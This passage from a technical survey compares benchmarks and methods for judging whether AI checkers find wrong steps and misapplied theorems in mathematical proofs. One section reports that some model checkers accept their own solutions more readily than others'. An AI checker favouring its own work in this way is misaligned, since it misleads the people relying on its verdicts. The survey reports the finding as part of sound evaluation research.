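These experiments show that training can improve error detection in general. They don't show whether a trained judge checks a theorem's conditions, because none of the studies reports a separate detection rate for that kind of error. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) include side conditions in their labeling criteria. Experts score proposed steps for Lean proofs from 1 to 5, and a relevant idea that lacks a necessary side condition should score lower than a complete one. But the planned measures are the overall error and correlation of the scores and how often the judge ranks a correct proposal above a flawed one, so a judge could do well without noticing missing conditions.

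Labels from continuations seem the least likely to teach a judge to check a rule's conditions, since they reward a step that breaks a condition whenever the answer is unaffected. Human and formal labels give the right verdict in such cases, provided that the labeller notices the problem or the formal step uses the same rule as the prose. Even with correct labels, a judge may learn to rely on an easier cue. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed proofs whose failing step contained phrases such as "does not follow", because these would reveal the label. One of their published training examples still describes its bad step as "the weak point of this attempted construction". They also balanced correct and incorrect proofs within each source, since most incorrect proofs came from one collection and most correct ones from another.

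A direct test would use pairs of solutions with nearly identical wording, where a theorem's condition holds in one and fails in the other. Half of the invalid solutions should still reach the right answer. The two limits above and a quotient on which L'Hôpital's rule works would be one source of such cases. A judge that has learned to check conditions would reject the invalid step whatever the answer, while one that has learned to predict success would accept it more often when the answer is right.

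## Measuring whether checkers find the wrong step

In most tests of checkers, researchers collect solutions, usually written by models, ask experts to mark the wrong steps, and compare the checker's verdicts with the experts' marks.

### The tasks and the score

A benchmark can ask a checker to do any of the following:

- label every step as sound or wrong;
- judge the whole solution, which counts as sound only if every step is;
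- name the first wrong step, or say that there is none.

In the first-error task, a checker gets no credit for rejecting a faulty solution if it names the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure, and *FaithSieve* (2026) reports accuracy both with and without requiring the exact location of the error.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure because it depends on how many of the solutions are faulty. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify therefore measure accuracy on sound and faulty cases separately, then take the harmonic mean. If s is the accuracy on sound cases and f the accuracy on faulty ones, the score is

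2sf / (s + f).

Suppose a first-error benchmark has 40 sound solutions and 60 faulty ones:

| Checker | Sound solutions accepted | Right step named in faulty ones | Plain accuracy | Average of s and f | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 40 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 40% | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 36 (90%) | 18 (30%) | 54% | 60 | 45 |
| Even | 24 (60%) | 36 (60%) | 60% | 60 | 60 |

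Unlike the average, the harmonic mean distinguishes the lenient checker from the even one. It is zero for the checker that approves everything, because f is zero, and would be zero for one that rejects everything, because s is zero.

Many papers use the name F1 for the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on sound steps and its accuracy on wrong steps. F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which depend on which class counts as positive, and papers differ on this. Pandit and colleagues treat a sound step as positive, so a false positive is a wrong step that the checker accepts, while Barkallah and colleagues treat a wrong step as positive, so a false positive is a sound step that the checker rejects. If a checker accepts 90 of 100 sound steps and catches 60 of 100 wrong ones, the harmonic mean of its two accuracies is 72%. Its ordinary F1 is 71% if wrong steps are positive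 and 78% if sound steps are.

### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024. It has 3,400 solutions written by twelve open Qwen and Llama models, 400 to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to harder problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Some models put a paragraph break after nearly every sentence and others used hardly any, so Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B insert new ones. In doing this, Qwen2.5-72B altered the text of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions. Zheng and colleagues dropped the solutions whose final answer changed, but a few smaller alterations may remain.

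At least three experts with doctoral-level training read each solution, with a reference solution to help them, and looked for the earliest error. Their guidelines describe four kinds:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a wrongly applied formula;
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption;
- conceptual errors, which misunderstand or misapply a concept;
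- completeness errors, which leave out a condition or justification that the solution's validity depends on.

The misuse of L'Hôpital's rule in step 3 of the limit solution fits all four descriptions, so even if the annotators had recorded each error's type, readers could learn little from the labels about how well checkers detect misapplied theorems.

Half of the solutions had the right final answer. Of these, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a right answer was therefore little evidence that the derivation was sound. Zheng and colleagues tested models much weaker than current ones, so these rates are probably out of date, but the rates rose with difficulty for every model.

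In the first results, prompted general models scored higher than process reward models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The best process reward model, which Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels, scored 56.5. Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from sampled continuations, scored 31.5 overall, with 47.9 on GSM8K and 23.8 on Omni-MATH.

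Trained scorers have improved since then. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains one that reads the later steps of a solution and its earlier verdicts before judging a step. In their analysis, adding the later steps reduced how often the scorer named the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases. Later steps would also help with the limit solution, since step 4 reveals the error in step 3. The larger, 14-billion-parameter version of the scorer reached 75.8 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues claim a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but their results include an earlier scorer, GenPRM, that is only 1.5 points behind and half the size.

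### Planted errors

Expert labels are slow to collect, and experts may disagree about where an error is. *PRMBench* (2025) avoids this by starting from correct solutions and having a language model insert mistakes, with people checking the results. The builders know where each mistake is and what type they asked for, so they can compare how well a checker detects different types.

Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. When a model misuses a theorem, it usually continues as if the step were correct, so the rest of the solution is consistent with the mistake. An inserted error may clash with the surrounding text, and a checker could detect the clash without analyzing the mathematics. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a checker would catch natural ones. A low score on a particular type of error is more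 informative, because the checker missed errors that may be easier to detect than natural ones.

### Hard2Verify

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent competitions, including 39 from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists and 12 from the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, such as those with a few very long steps, which left 200. More than three quarters of these solutions answer open-ended questions, so a checker can't succeed on them by comparing the final answer with a memorized one.

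A team of 52 annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average. When a step used a theorem, the annotators had to confirm that all its assumptions held and that the solution applied its conclusion correctly. When a solution said that a case followed "by a similar argument", they had to confirm that the argument applied to that case. If the proof left out a case, the error didn't belong to any particular step, so they marked the last one.

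They also had to mark steps that inherited an earlier error as wrong, and under this rule 780 of the steps (42%) are wrong. A single early error can cause a long run of steps to be labeled wrong, so a checker that finds it and marks every later step wrong can score well on those steps without examining them.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers. The table shows seven of them. The last three columns give the harmonic-mean score on each task.

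| Checker | Sound steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
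| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Weak checkers accept nearly every step. Llama accepted slightly more sound steps than GPT-5 but caught only a tenth of the wrong ones. On the first-error task, it found the first wrong step in about 2 of 158 faulty solutions, although it had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench.

Pandit and colleagues examined errors that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-range checker, missed. In one solution, Gemini showed that an equality held at a single point, then used it as if it held for every input. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS accepted it without mentioning the generalisation.

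Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task here. Of the faulty solutions, it rejected 78% but correctly located the error in only 28%. It also rejected 44% of the fully sound solutions. These percentages are consistent with a test on just 100 solutions, 18 of them sound. The exact score is therefore uncertain, but sampling error can't explain a 41-point drop.

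Random guessing would score about 10 on the first-error task, so Pandit and colleagues are too harsh when they describe this as worse than random guessing, which they take to score 50. Solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps, so a guesser who tosses a coin to decide whether there is an error, then picks a step at random, would name the right step in about 5% of faulty solutions.

#### The effect of the question

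A checker that labels every step also identifies the first error. Pandit and colleagues compared this method with asking for the first error directly. Labelling every step raised GPT-5's first-error score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS's from 45.2 to 33.6. They suggest that labelling makes checkers examine each step more closely, which helps only those that are capable enough.

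Asking directly for the first incorrect step may also make a checker more likely to report an error that isn't there. Gemini accepted 81% of the fully sound solutions when it labelled each step, but only 52% when asked for the first incorrect step, even though the prompt allowed it to answer that there was none.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, that the prompt affected the results of all six models they tested. With better prompts, the fairly small Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a benchmark score describes a model together with its prompt.

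#### Self-checking and extra computation

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three solvers check all the solutions, including its own. GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to accept a sound step if they had written it. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the sound steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other solvers' solutions, and GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver.

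They then compared the share of steps that each model wrote correctly with the share that it later judged correctly. The second share was higher on nearly every problem, and they conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a checker that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps that were written correctly, so its two shares would be equal. The comparison therefore shows only that these models check better than they would by approving every step.

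Checkers scored higher at labelling steps when they reasoned for longer. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5's from about 76 to 86. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B gave almost no improvement. Pandit and colleagues think this is because a checker has to work through the steps in order. A majority vote also can't catch an error that most of the checks miss.

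### Scores of newer models

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran several 2026 models on these benchmarks while evaluating their own verifier. The table adds Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, for comparison. The Hard2Verify column gives the average of two accuracies, one on sound solutions and one on faulty solutions, so it is not comparable with the first-error scores above. The other columns use the same measures as the earlier comparison of LeanPRM verifiers.

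| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 58.4 |

ProcessBench and PRMBench no longer separate strong checkers from weak ones. Qwen3-8B matches GPT-5.6 Sol on both, but scores far below it on the two benchmarks made of olympiad solutions. None of the newer models reaches the 87.9 that o1-mini scored on ProcessBench in 2024. They are much better at mathematics than o1-mini, so their lower scores probably come from the prompt, which asked for a label on every step, and from differences between the models' judgments and the benchmark's labels about what counts as an error.

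Scores on Hard2Verify haven't clearly risen either. GPT-5 scored 89.7 on the same measure in the original tests, higher than any model in the table, though again with a different prompt. Models can still improve on IMO-GradingBench.

### When experts name different steps

A checker can lose points for disagreeing with a debatable label. In the limit solution, one annotator could name step 3 as the first error, while another could assume that step 3 includes the usual condition "provided this limit exists" and name step 5.

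For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues first gave each solution to three experts. If they disagreed, more experts read it until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts agreed. The table shows the percentage of the remaining solutions on which the first three experts agreed.

| Problems | Faulty solutions | Sound solutions |
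|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7 | 95.9 |
| MATH | 59.4 | 91.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 85.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8 | 80.1 |

Even on grade-school problems, the first three experts disagreed on a third of the faulty solutions. Some of these disagreements must be about whether there is an error and others only about where it is, but the published figures don't separate the two. The true rates of agreement are lower, because the table leaves out the discarded solutions. If three of five experts named step 3 of the limit solution and two named step 5, the label would be step 3. If two named each and the fifth found no error, the solution would be discarded. ProcessBench therefore probably contains fewer ambiguous errors than a checker would meet in practice.

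Each Hard2Verify solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review to settle disagreements, but Pandit and colleagues don't report how often the annotators disagreed. Under Hard2Verify's instruction to check a theorem's assumptions, step 3 of the limit solution is wrong, step 4 is sound because it doesn't depend on step 3, and step 5 is wrong. A checker that found only step 5 wrong would label four of the five steps correctly and reach the right verdict on the whole solution, but get no credit on the first-error task.

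Benchmarks also differ on whether a true but unjustified step is an error, and the LeanPRM labels are stricter about this than ProcessBench. After Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one of their verifiers further, it flagged an earlier step than the experts did in 379 ProcessBench solutions, up from 158. This increase is consistent with the verifier learning the stricter rule, although some of the early flags may be mistakes.

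#### A debatable label in LeanPRM-Bench

A proof in LeanPRM-Bench shows how hard it can be to tell who is right. The theorem states that among 1,985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 23, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof sorts the numbers by which of the nine possible primes appear an odd number of times in their factorizations, which gives 2⁹ = 512 types. The product of two numbers of the same type is a perfect square.

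Step 5 is the claim that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs of matching type. Step 6 is the claim that taking the square root of each pair's product gives as many different roots as there are pairs from step 5. The benchmark labels step 5 as the first error because it lacks a justification for its count. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both flagged step 6 as the first error, so both answers were incorrect.

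But step 5 looks sound. Whenever more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must have the same type, and one can set them aside and repeat. Step 6 has a gap, because different pairs can have the same root. For example, 2 × 32 and 4 × 16 both equal 8². The proof doesn't address this case, though the repair is easy, since two such pairs give four numbers whose product is a fourth power. Step 5 got the label because the matching line of Lean failed, and that line already describes the pairs by their roots. The two models that lost credit for naming step 6 therefore seem to have named the right step.

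### Labelling the error that matters

The earliest error may also be trivial, so *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks experts to read the whole proof and distinguish fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction. Its test for checkers, VerifierBench, has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level.

One of the proofs is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter among curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 makes a recoverable error by using the wrong sign convention for curvature. Step 9 makes a fatal one. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle and concludes that the circle is the shortest, without proving that a shortest curve exists. On a benchmark that records only the first error, a checker that flagged the sign error and missed the fatal one would get a perfect score.

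Kong and colleagues' guidelines give an invalid use of a theorem as an example of a fatal error, so step 3 of the limit solution would be fatal. An annotator who thinks the step only needs a "provided" clause could still call it recoverable and name step 5 as the fatal error. The scheme at least lets the annotator record both errors.

Each checker gets one score for its verdict alone and a second for its verdict and reasons together. For the second score, another model compares the checker's objections with the expert's notes. A checker gets full credit for finding every relevant error, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing lesser ones, 0.5 for rejecting the proof for mostly wrong reasons, and 0 for the wrong verdict.

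| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Average credit on invalid proofs (%) | Score, verdict only | Score with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

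Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, as the weaker checkers on Hard2Verify did. But its objections to the ones it rejected were usually right, earning about 92% of the possible credit. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly twice as many but earned only about 75% of the possible credit on them. A rejection for the wrong reasons still earns half credit, so the score with reasons overstates how often a checker's reasons are right.

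These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave different verdicts in repeated checks. Under their labelling rules, a proof whose only error is recoverable is still not fully correct, so a checker can lose points for missing a slip in notation. The experts saw model-written assessments while they labelled the proofs. They were told not to trust these by default, but the assessments may still have influenced the labels.

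On 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both halves of the benchmark, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models. The correlation between proof writing and the overall checking score was only 0.21, partly because strong provers such as GPT-5.5 also rejected many valid proofs.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) avoids the labelling problem with BrokenArXiv, a test in which models are asked to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so it can be labelled wrong without anyone locating the error. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did. The test measures whether a solver recognises that it has no proof, which is a different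 skill from finding the wrong step in someone else's proof.

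## Theorems used outside their conditions

Most benchmark scores don't separate misapplied theorems from other errors. The clearest accounts of how theorems get misapplied come from mathematicians who have examined individual proofs, especially for First Proof.

### Cases from First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) put its first batch of ten questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Ten mathematicians each contributed one question from their own unpublished research and commented on the best answers.

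Some answers to question 7, a topology question, used a rule about the Euler characteristic. The Euler characteristic of a shape built from finitely many pieces is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, and so on with alternating signs in higher dimensions. If one such shape covers another in two layers, it has twice as many pieces of each kind, so its Euler characteristic is twice that of the other shape. For example, a sphere has Euler characteristic 2 and covers the projective plane, which has Euler characteristic 1, in two layers.

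An infinite shape has no such count, so mathematicians define its Euler characteristic differently, and the doubling rule can fail. Shmuel Weinberger, who contributed the question, describes an infinite space that covers another in two layers although both have Euler characteristic 1, so the rule would give 1 = 2. Aletheia made the same mistake in the proof that only Sun's method rejected.

Question 1 concerns a probability measure from quantum field theory in three dimensions. Here too, a model started from the claim that this measure is equivalent to a simpler one, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had called "a fundamental result". Two measures are equivalent if the same events have probability zero under both. Martin Hairer, who contributed the question, explains that the claim is true in two dimensions. It is false in three, because some event is certain under one measure and has probability zero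 under the other. Since the model cited no theorem, this is strictly a hidden premise, but the premise is a real theorem with its condition on the dimension left out.

A condition can also hold at the start of a solution but fail by the step that relies on it. Question 8 asks whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. One answer smooths the corners first and then applies a second procedure to the edges. That procedure depends on the shape of the surface near each edge, which smoothing the corners has already changed.

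Abouzaid and colleagues describe similar errors in the second batch, which about 30 specialists refereed. Before the test, Richard Schwartz had proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined to itself after a half twist, must be at least √3 times as long as it is wide. Paper bends but doesn't stretch, so the theorem covers only maps that preserve distances. Problem 2 involves maps that squeeze triangles and so change distances. Momus, a Princeton system that runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, applied the bound to them anyway. The other three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's proof to the new maps.

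In problem 5, the difficulty is showing that a random process has only one invariant measure, meaning a distribution that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if its conclusion held from every starting point, but it holds only from almost every starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero.

A toy process shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose a point at 0 stays there, while a point anywhere else between 0 and 1 jumps to a random place in that interval. From almost every starting point, the next position is uniformly distributed. But the process has two invariant measures, the uniform one and the one concentrated at 0. ChatGPT had identified the stronger version as the key point in its solution, so the wrong citation concealed the main difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection.

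A proof that cites a theorem for more than it states can sometimes be repaired by citing a stronger result. On problem 2, ChatGPT credited the mathematician Michael Sadowsky with a smooth Möbius band, although his construction is only smooth enough to have continuous first derivatives. A 1977 paper by other mathematicians contains the stronger result, so replacing the reference repairs the proof. On problem 8, ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, cited a paper that proves the necessary fact only in a special case. The referees think the general fact is probably true, but nobody has published a proof, and they expect one to take substantial work. To judge how serious such an error is, a checker has to find out what else has been proved.

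The referees flagged at least 12 of the 39 submissions for a citation that was wrong, did not support the claim or did not exist. Such errors are easy to miss because a person who can name an advanced theorem usually knows when it applies. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid says that checking the first batch was surprisingly difficult, and that it is tempting to think no human who understood the words would make such a mistake.

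Newer systems get more of these problems right. In the third batch, from October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). In the second batch, ProofCouncil had solved seven and OpenAI's model at the time had solved five. *From Solvers to Research* points out that both the problems and the scoring changed, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

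First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, but a solution can lose marks for attribution just by failing to credit earlier work, so the other six did not necessarily misapply a theorem. None of these scores shows how often current systems use a theorem outside its conditions.

### An audit of eight proofs

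Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried to detect unsupported claims automatically. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer questions 1, 2 and 5 from First Proof's first batch, which gave them eight proofs. None of the answers was right, and one of the two researchers read every proof and found that each depended on at least one unsupported claim.

Their audit has two stages. A program searches for phrases that often introduce an unjustified claim, such as "fundamental result", "standard argument" and "clearly". A smaller Gemini model then reads each sentence the program finds, with 300 characters of context, and decides whether it makes a nontrivial claim that the argument needs and doesn't support. The audit flagged five sentences in four of the proofs, and the human reader agreed with all five. It missed the unsupported claims in the other four proofs:

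- An answer to question 2 used a theorem about a certain integral. The integral in the question contains an additional matrix, and the question is about what that matrix does. The model applied the theorem as if the matrix had no effect.
- Two answers to question 5 took results that mathematicians had proved in one setting and used them unchanged in another.
- An answer to question 1 expanded a power of a sum as in ordinary algebra. In this three-dimensional theory, the formula needs correction terms.

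Banerjee and Bhattacharjee write that comparing the hypotheses of named theorems with the setting would have caught three of the four. The exception is the expansion in question 1, which has no named theorem to look up. The prediction is plausible, but they didn't build such a check. They also describe the question 5 proofs inconsistently, mentioning classical results about "slice filtrations" in one place and the tom Dieck splitting theorem in another. If those proofs never named the result they used, a checker would first have to identify it.

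With only eight proofs, the 95% interval for the audit's 50% detection rate runs from about 22% to 78%. Only one person judged the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025 that was weaker than the best systems even then. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose the three questions because First Proof had reported fabricated citations or unsupported claims on them, so the rate of eight out of eight is weak evidence about other problems.

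The misses occurred because a search for evasive phrases or fabricated citations will not find a real theorem that a model confidently applies by name outside its conditions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also ran a tool that looked up all 22 references in the eight proofs. It matched 16 of them to papers, and nobody confirmed that any of the other six was fabricated. The matching was loose, and the tool once accepted a paper on gravitational waves because an author had the right surname. But even a perfect tool of this kind would have accepted the reference in the question 2 answer, because the theorem exists.

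### Planted errors in 95 proofs

Saldivar and Slivinski compared how well Theoria's set of step judges and a whole-proof judge catch different kinds of error. Both checkers used GPT-5.5 with web search. A model generated 95 proofs with one planted error each, in 15 subjects ranging from algebra to biology and economics.

| Planted error | Proofs | Theoria caught | Whole-proof judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|
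| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Theoria caught 12 errors that the whole-proof judge missed, and the judge caught one that Theoria missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.3% of the time. Theoria's advantage on these proofs is therefore unlikely to be luck, and most of it comes from catching hidden premises.

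The equal scores on misapplied theorems agree with Saldivar and Slivinski's prediction that their format would not help with this error, since the judge has to know a theorem's conditions in either format. But the result barely tests the prediction. The whole-proof judge missed only one of the 14 misapplied theorems, so Theoria could have beaten it by at most one, which could easily be luck. To pass a conventional significance test, Theoria would have to catch at least six misapplied theorems that the judge missed, and miss none that the judge caught. If the judge misses one in 14, that would take about 84 such proofs. The 95% interval for 13 out of 14 runs from about 69% to 99%, so the two checkers' true detection rates could differ considerably.

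The whole-proof judge caught at least 90% of the errors in every category except hidden premises, so Theoria's advantage may have appeared there mainly because the judge found those errors hard. A set of 24 handmade proofs doesn't help settle this, because both checkers caught all three of its misapplied theorems and the judge missed only two errors, both hidden premises.

The boundary between the categories is also unclear, because an unstated side condition can count as a hidden premise, as in the limit solution. Some of the 32 hidden premises may be side conditions of ordinary rules. If so, Theoria's format does help with some errors of this kind.

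### Comparing a theorem with the step that uses it

Listing a rule's conditions and looking for each one in the solution exposed the gap in the L'Hôpital example. A checker can do the same with a research proof, as well as compare the theorem's conclusion with the claim and look for counterexamples. For example, two answers to question 7 contain the same false lemma about fixed points (points that a map leaves where they are). Weinberger refutes it with a map that shifts the whole real line, such as f(x) = x + 1.

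The lemma resembles the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem, which assigns a number to a map and concludes from that number that the map has a fixed point. A check of whether the theorem covers f(x) = x + 1 would go as follows:

1. Find the exact statement. If f is a continuous map from a compact triangulable space to itself, and its Lefschetz number is not 0, then f has at least one fixed point.
2. List the conditions, including any that appear only in the description of the objects. Here the space must be compact and triangulable, f must be continuous, and the Lefschetz number must not be 0.
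3. Match each condition to a fact that the solution has established. The map is continuous and, by the definition in the two answers, its Lefschetz number is −1. But the real line is not compact, because it goes on forever.
4. Compare the theorem's conclusion with the claim in the solution. Here they agree, since both say that a fixed point exists.
5. Look for a counterexample to the claim. The equation x + 1 = x has no solution, so the map has no fixed point and the claim is false.

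The word "compact" is easy to overlook in the first two parts of this check because it describes the space and doesn't look like a separate condition. A textbook may state it once at the start of a chapter and leave it out of the theorem. The finiteness condition in the Euler characteristic rule and the dimension in question 1 are similar background assumptions.

The checker finds the errors in the other First Proof cases at different steps. Matching conditions reveals the misuse of the Möbius band bound, because the maps in problem 2 don't preserve distances. It also reveals the error about the surface in question 8, but only if the checker compares the second procedure with the surface as it is after the first one. In problem 5, every condition of the cited theorem may well hold, and the error appears only when the checker compares "almost every starting point" with "every starting point".

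Matching conditions is probably the hardest part, since the models that Lyu and colleagues tested did badly even when they had the author's source. Whether a condition holds can also itself be a research question, as with the unproved fact in problem 8. A checker should therefore distinguish a false condition, which means the theorem doesn't apply, from one that the solution hasn't established, which leaves a gap that someone may be able to fill.

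Neither finding means that the conclusion is false, since a bad inference can still reach a true conclusion. A counterexample to the conclusion proves it false, which is one reason to look for a counterexample even after finding a failed condition.

A counterexample can also show that an argument is wrong before anyone finds the bad step. Weinberger observes that the model-written proofs for question 7 use only the facts that the space behaves like a finite complex and satisfies a symmetry called Poincaré duality. A published construction has both properties in the relevant sense, but the conclusion is false for it, so no proof that uses only those properties can be right.

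Question 4 is similar. It concerns an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real, which fails for some other polynomials. Nikhil Srivastava, who contributed the question, notes that one attempted proof never uses the fact that the operation in question keeps the roots real. The same proof would therefore apply where the inequality is false. A checker can look for an unused assumption like this without knowing the name of any theorem, but it still has to find the faulty step.

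### Tests of such checks

Barkallah and colleagues put most of this procedure into the prompt for their First Proof experiment. A separate check covers whether the proof addresses the assigned problem. This is useful because one system in the second batch proved a weaker theorem than the one assigned.

Both their block checker and the whole-proof judge had the instructions about outside theorems, so comparing the two doesn't measure what the instructions added. The results also cover every kind of error, not just misapplied theorems. To measure the instructions' effect, one would have to run the same checker with and without them and count misapplied theorems separately.

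The whole-proof judge's result is still discouraging, since it missed nearly half of the errors even with the full procedure in its prompt. The judge was GPT-5.5, which caught 13 of 14 planted misapplied theorems in the same role in the Theoria experiment. The two results cover different kinds of error, but the contrast suggests that errors in real research proofs are much harder to find than planted ones.

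Sun's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect, because the sentence-by-sentence checker lacked his rules about outside theorems. The two did equally well overall, but Sun's method rejected one invalid proof that the checker accepted, the one from Aletheia that misused the Euler characteristic rule. This is the kind of error the rules should catch. In repeat runs, though, the method didn't always reject that proof, and some of its reasons were poor.

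First Proof's results also show that a general instruction to check citations guarantees little. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the academic systems in the second batch tried to check their citations, but many citations were still wrong or missing. In the third batch, seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra, one of the models it runs on. That is a useful improvement in attribution, but it doesn't show whether ProofCouncil also checked each theorem's conditions more carefully.

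In an example from economics, Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had Claude Opus 4.8 design ways to reward honest grading. One proposal used peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. This method works only if the two people's private information is statistically related. In the proposal, the quantity used to score a grader was independent of the grader's own information, so reporting the same grade every time would earn at least as much as grading honestly. A reviewing agent in the same project caught the failed condition and rejected the proposal.

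In another of Koren's trials, GPT-5.5 was told to refute Claude's results, and the pair caught three false claims. A third trial, which had no outside reviewer, produced the most polished but least verified document. Koren tested the three arrangements on only one problem and warns that the remaining mathematics is unverified. The trials therefore show that a reviewer can catch such an error, but not how often.

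## False alarms, repeated checking and cost

A stricter checker usually misses fewer errors but rejects more sound proofs. After each false alarm, either somebody has to work out that the objection is wrong, or a sound proof gets thrown away.

Kong and colleagues describe two kinds of false alarm. In one, the checker requires detail that the reader doesn't need, such as a fresh derivation of a standard linear approximation. In the other, it interprets a term or convention differently from the writer. In their example, the checker expects a proof to build a certain family of sets from open intervals and rejects one that uses closed intervals, although both give the same family. Similarly, Sun's method left some valid proofs unverified because of assumptions that specialists take for granted.

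### Rejecting a proof if any run objects

A language model's verdict can change from one run to the next, so people often run a checker several times. Barkallah and colleagues combine their runs with the "pessimistic" rule, which rejects a proof if any run reports an error.

Suppose that each run objects to 5% of sound proofs and 30% of flawed ones. If the runs are independent and each has probability q of objecting, the chance that at least one of k runs objects is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ:

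| Runs (k) | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 51% |
| 4 | 19% | 76% |
| 8 | 34% | 94% |
| 16 | 56% | 99.7% |

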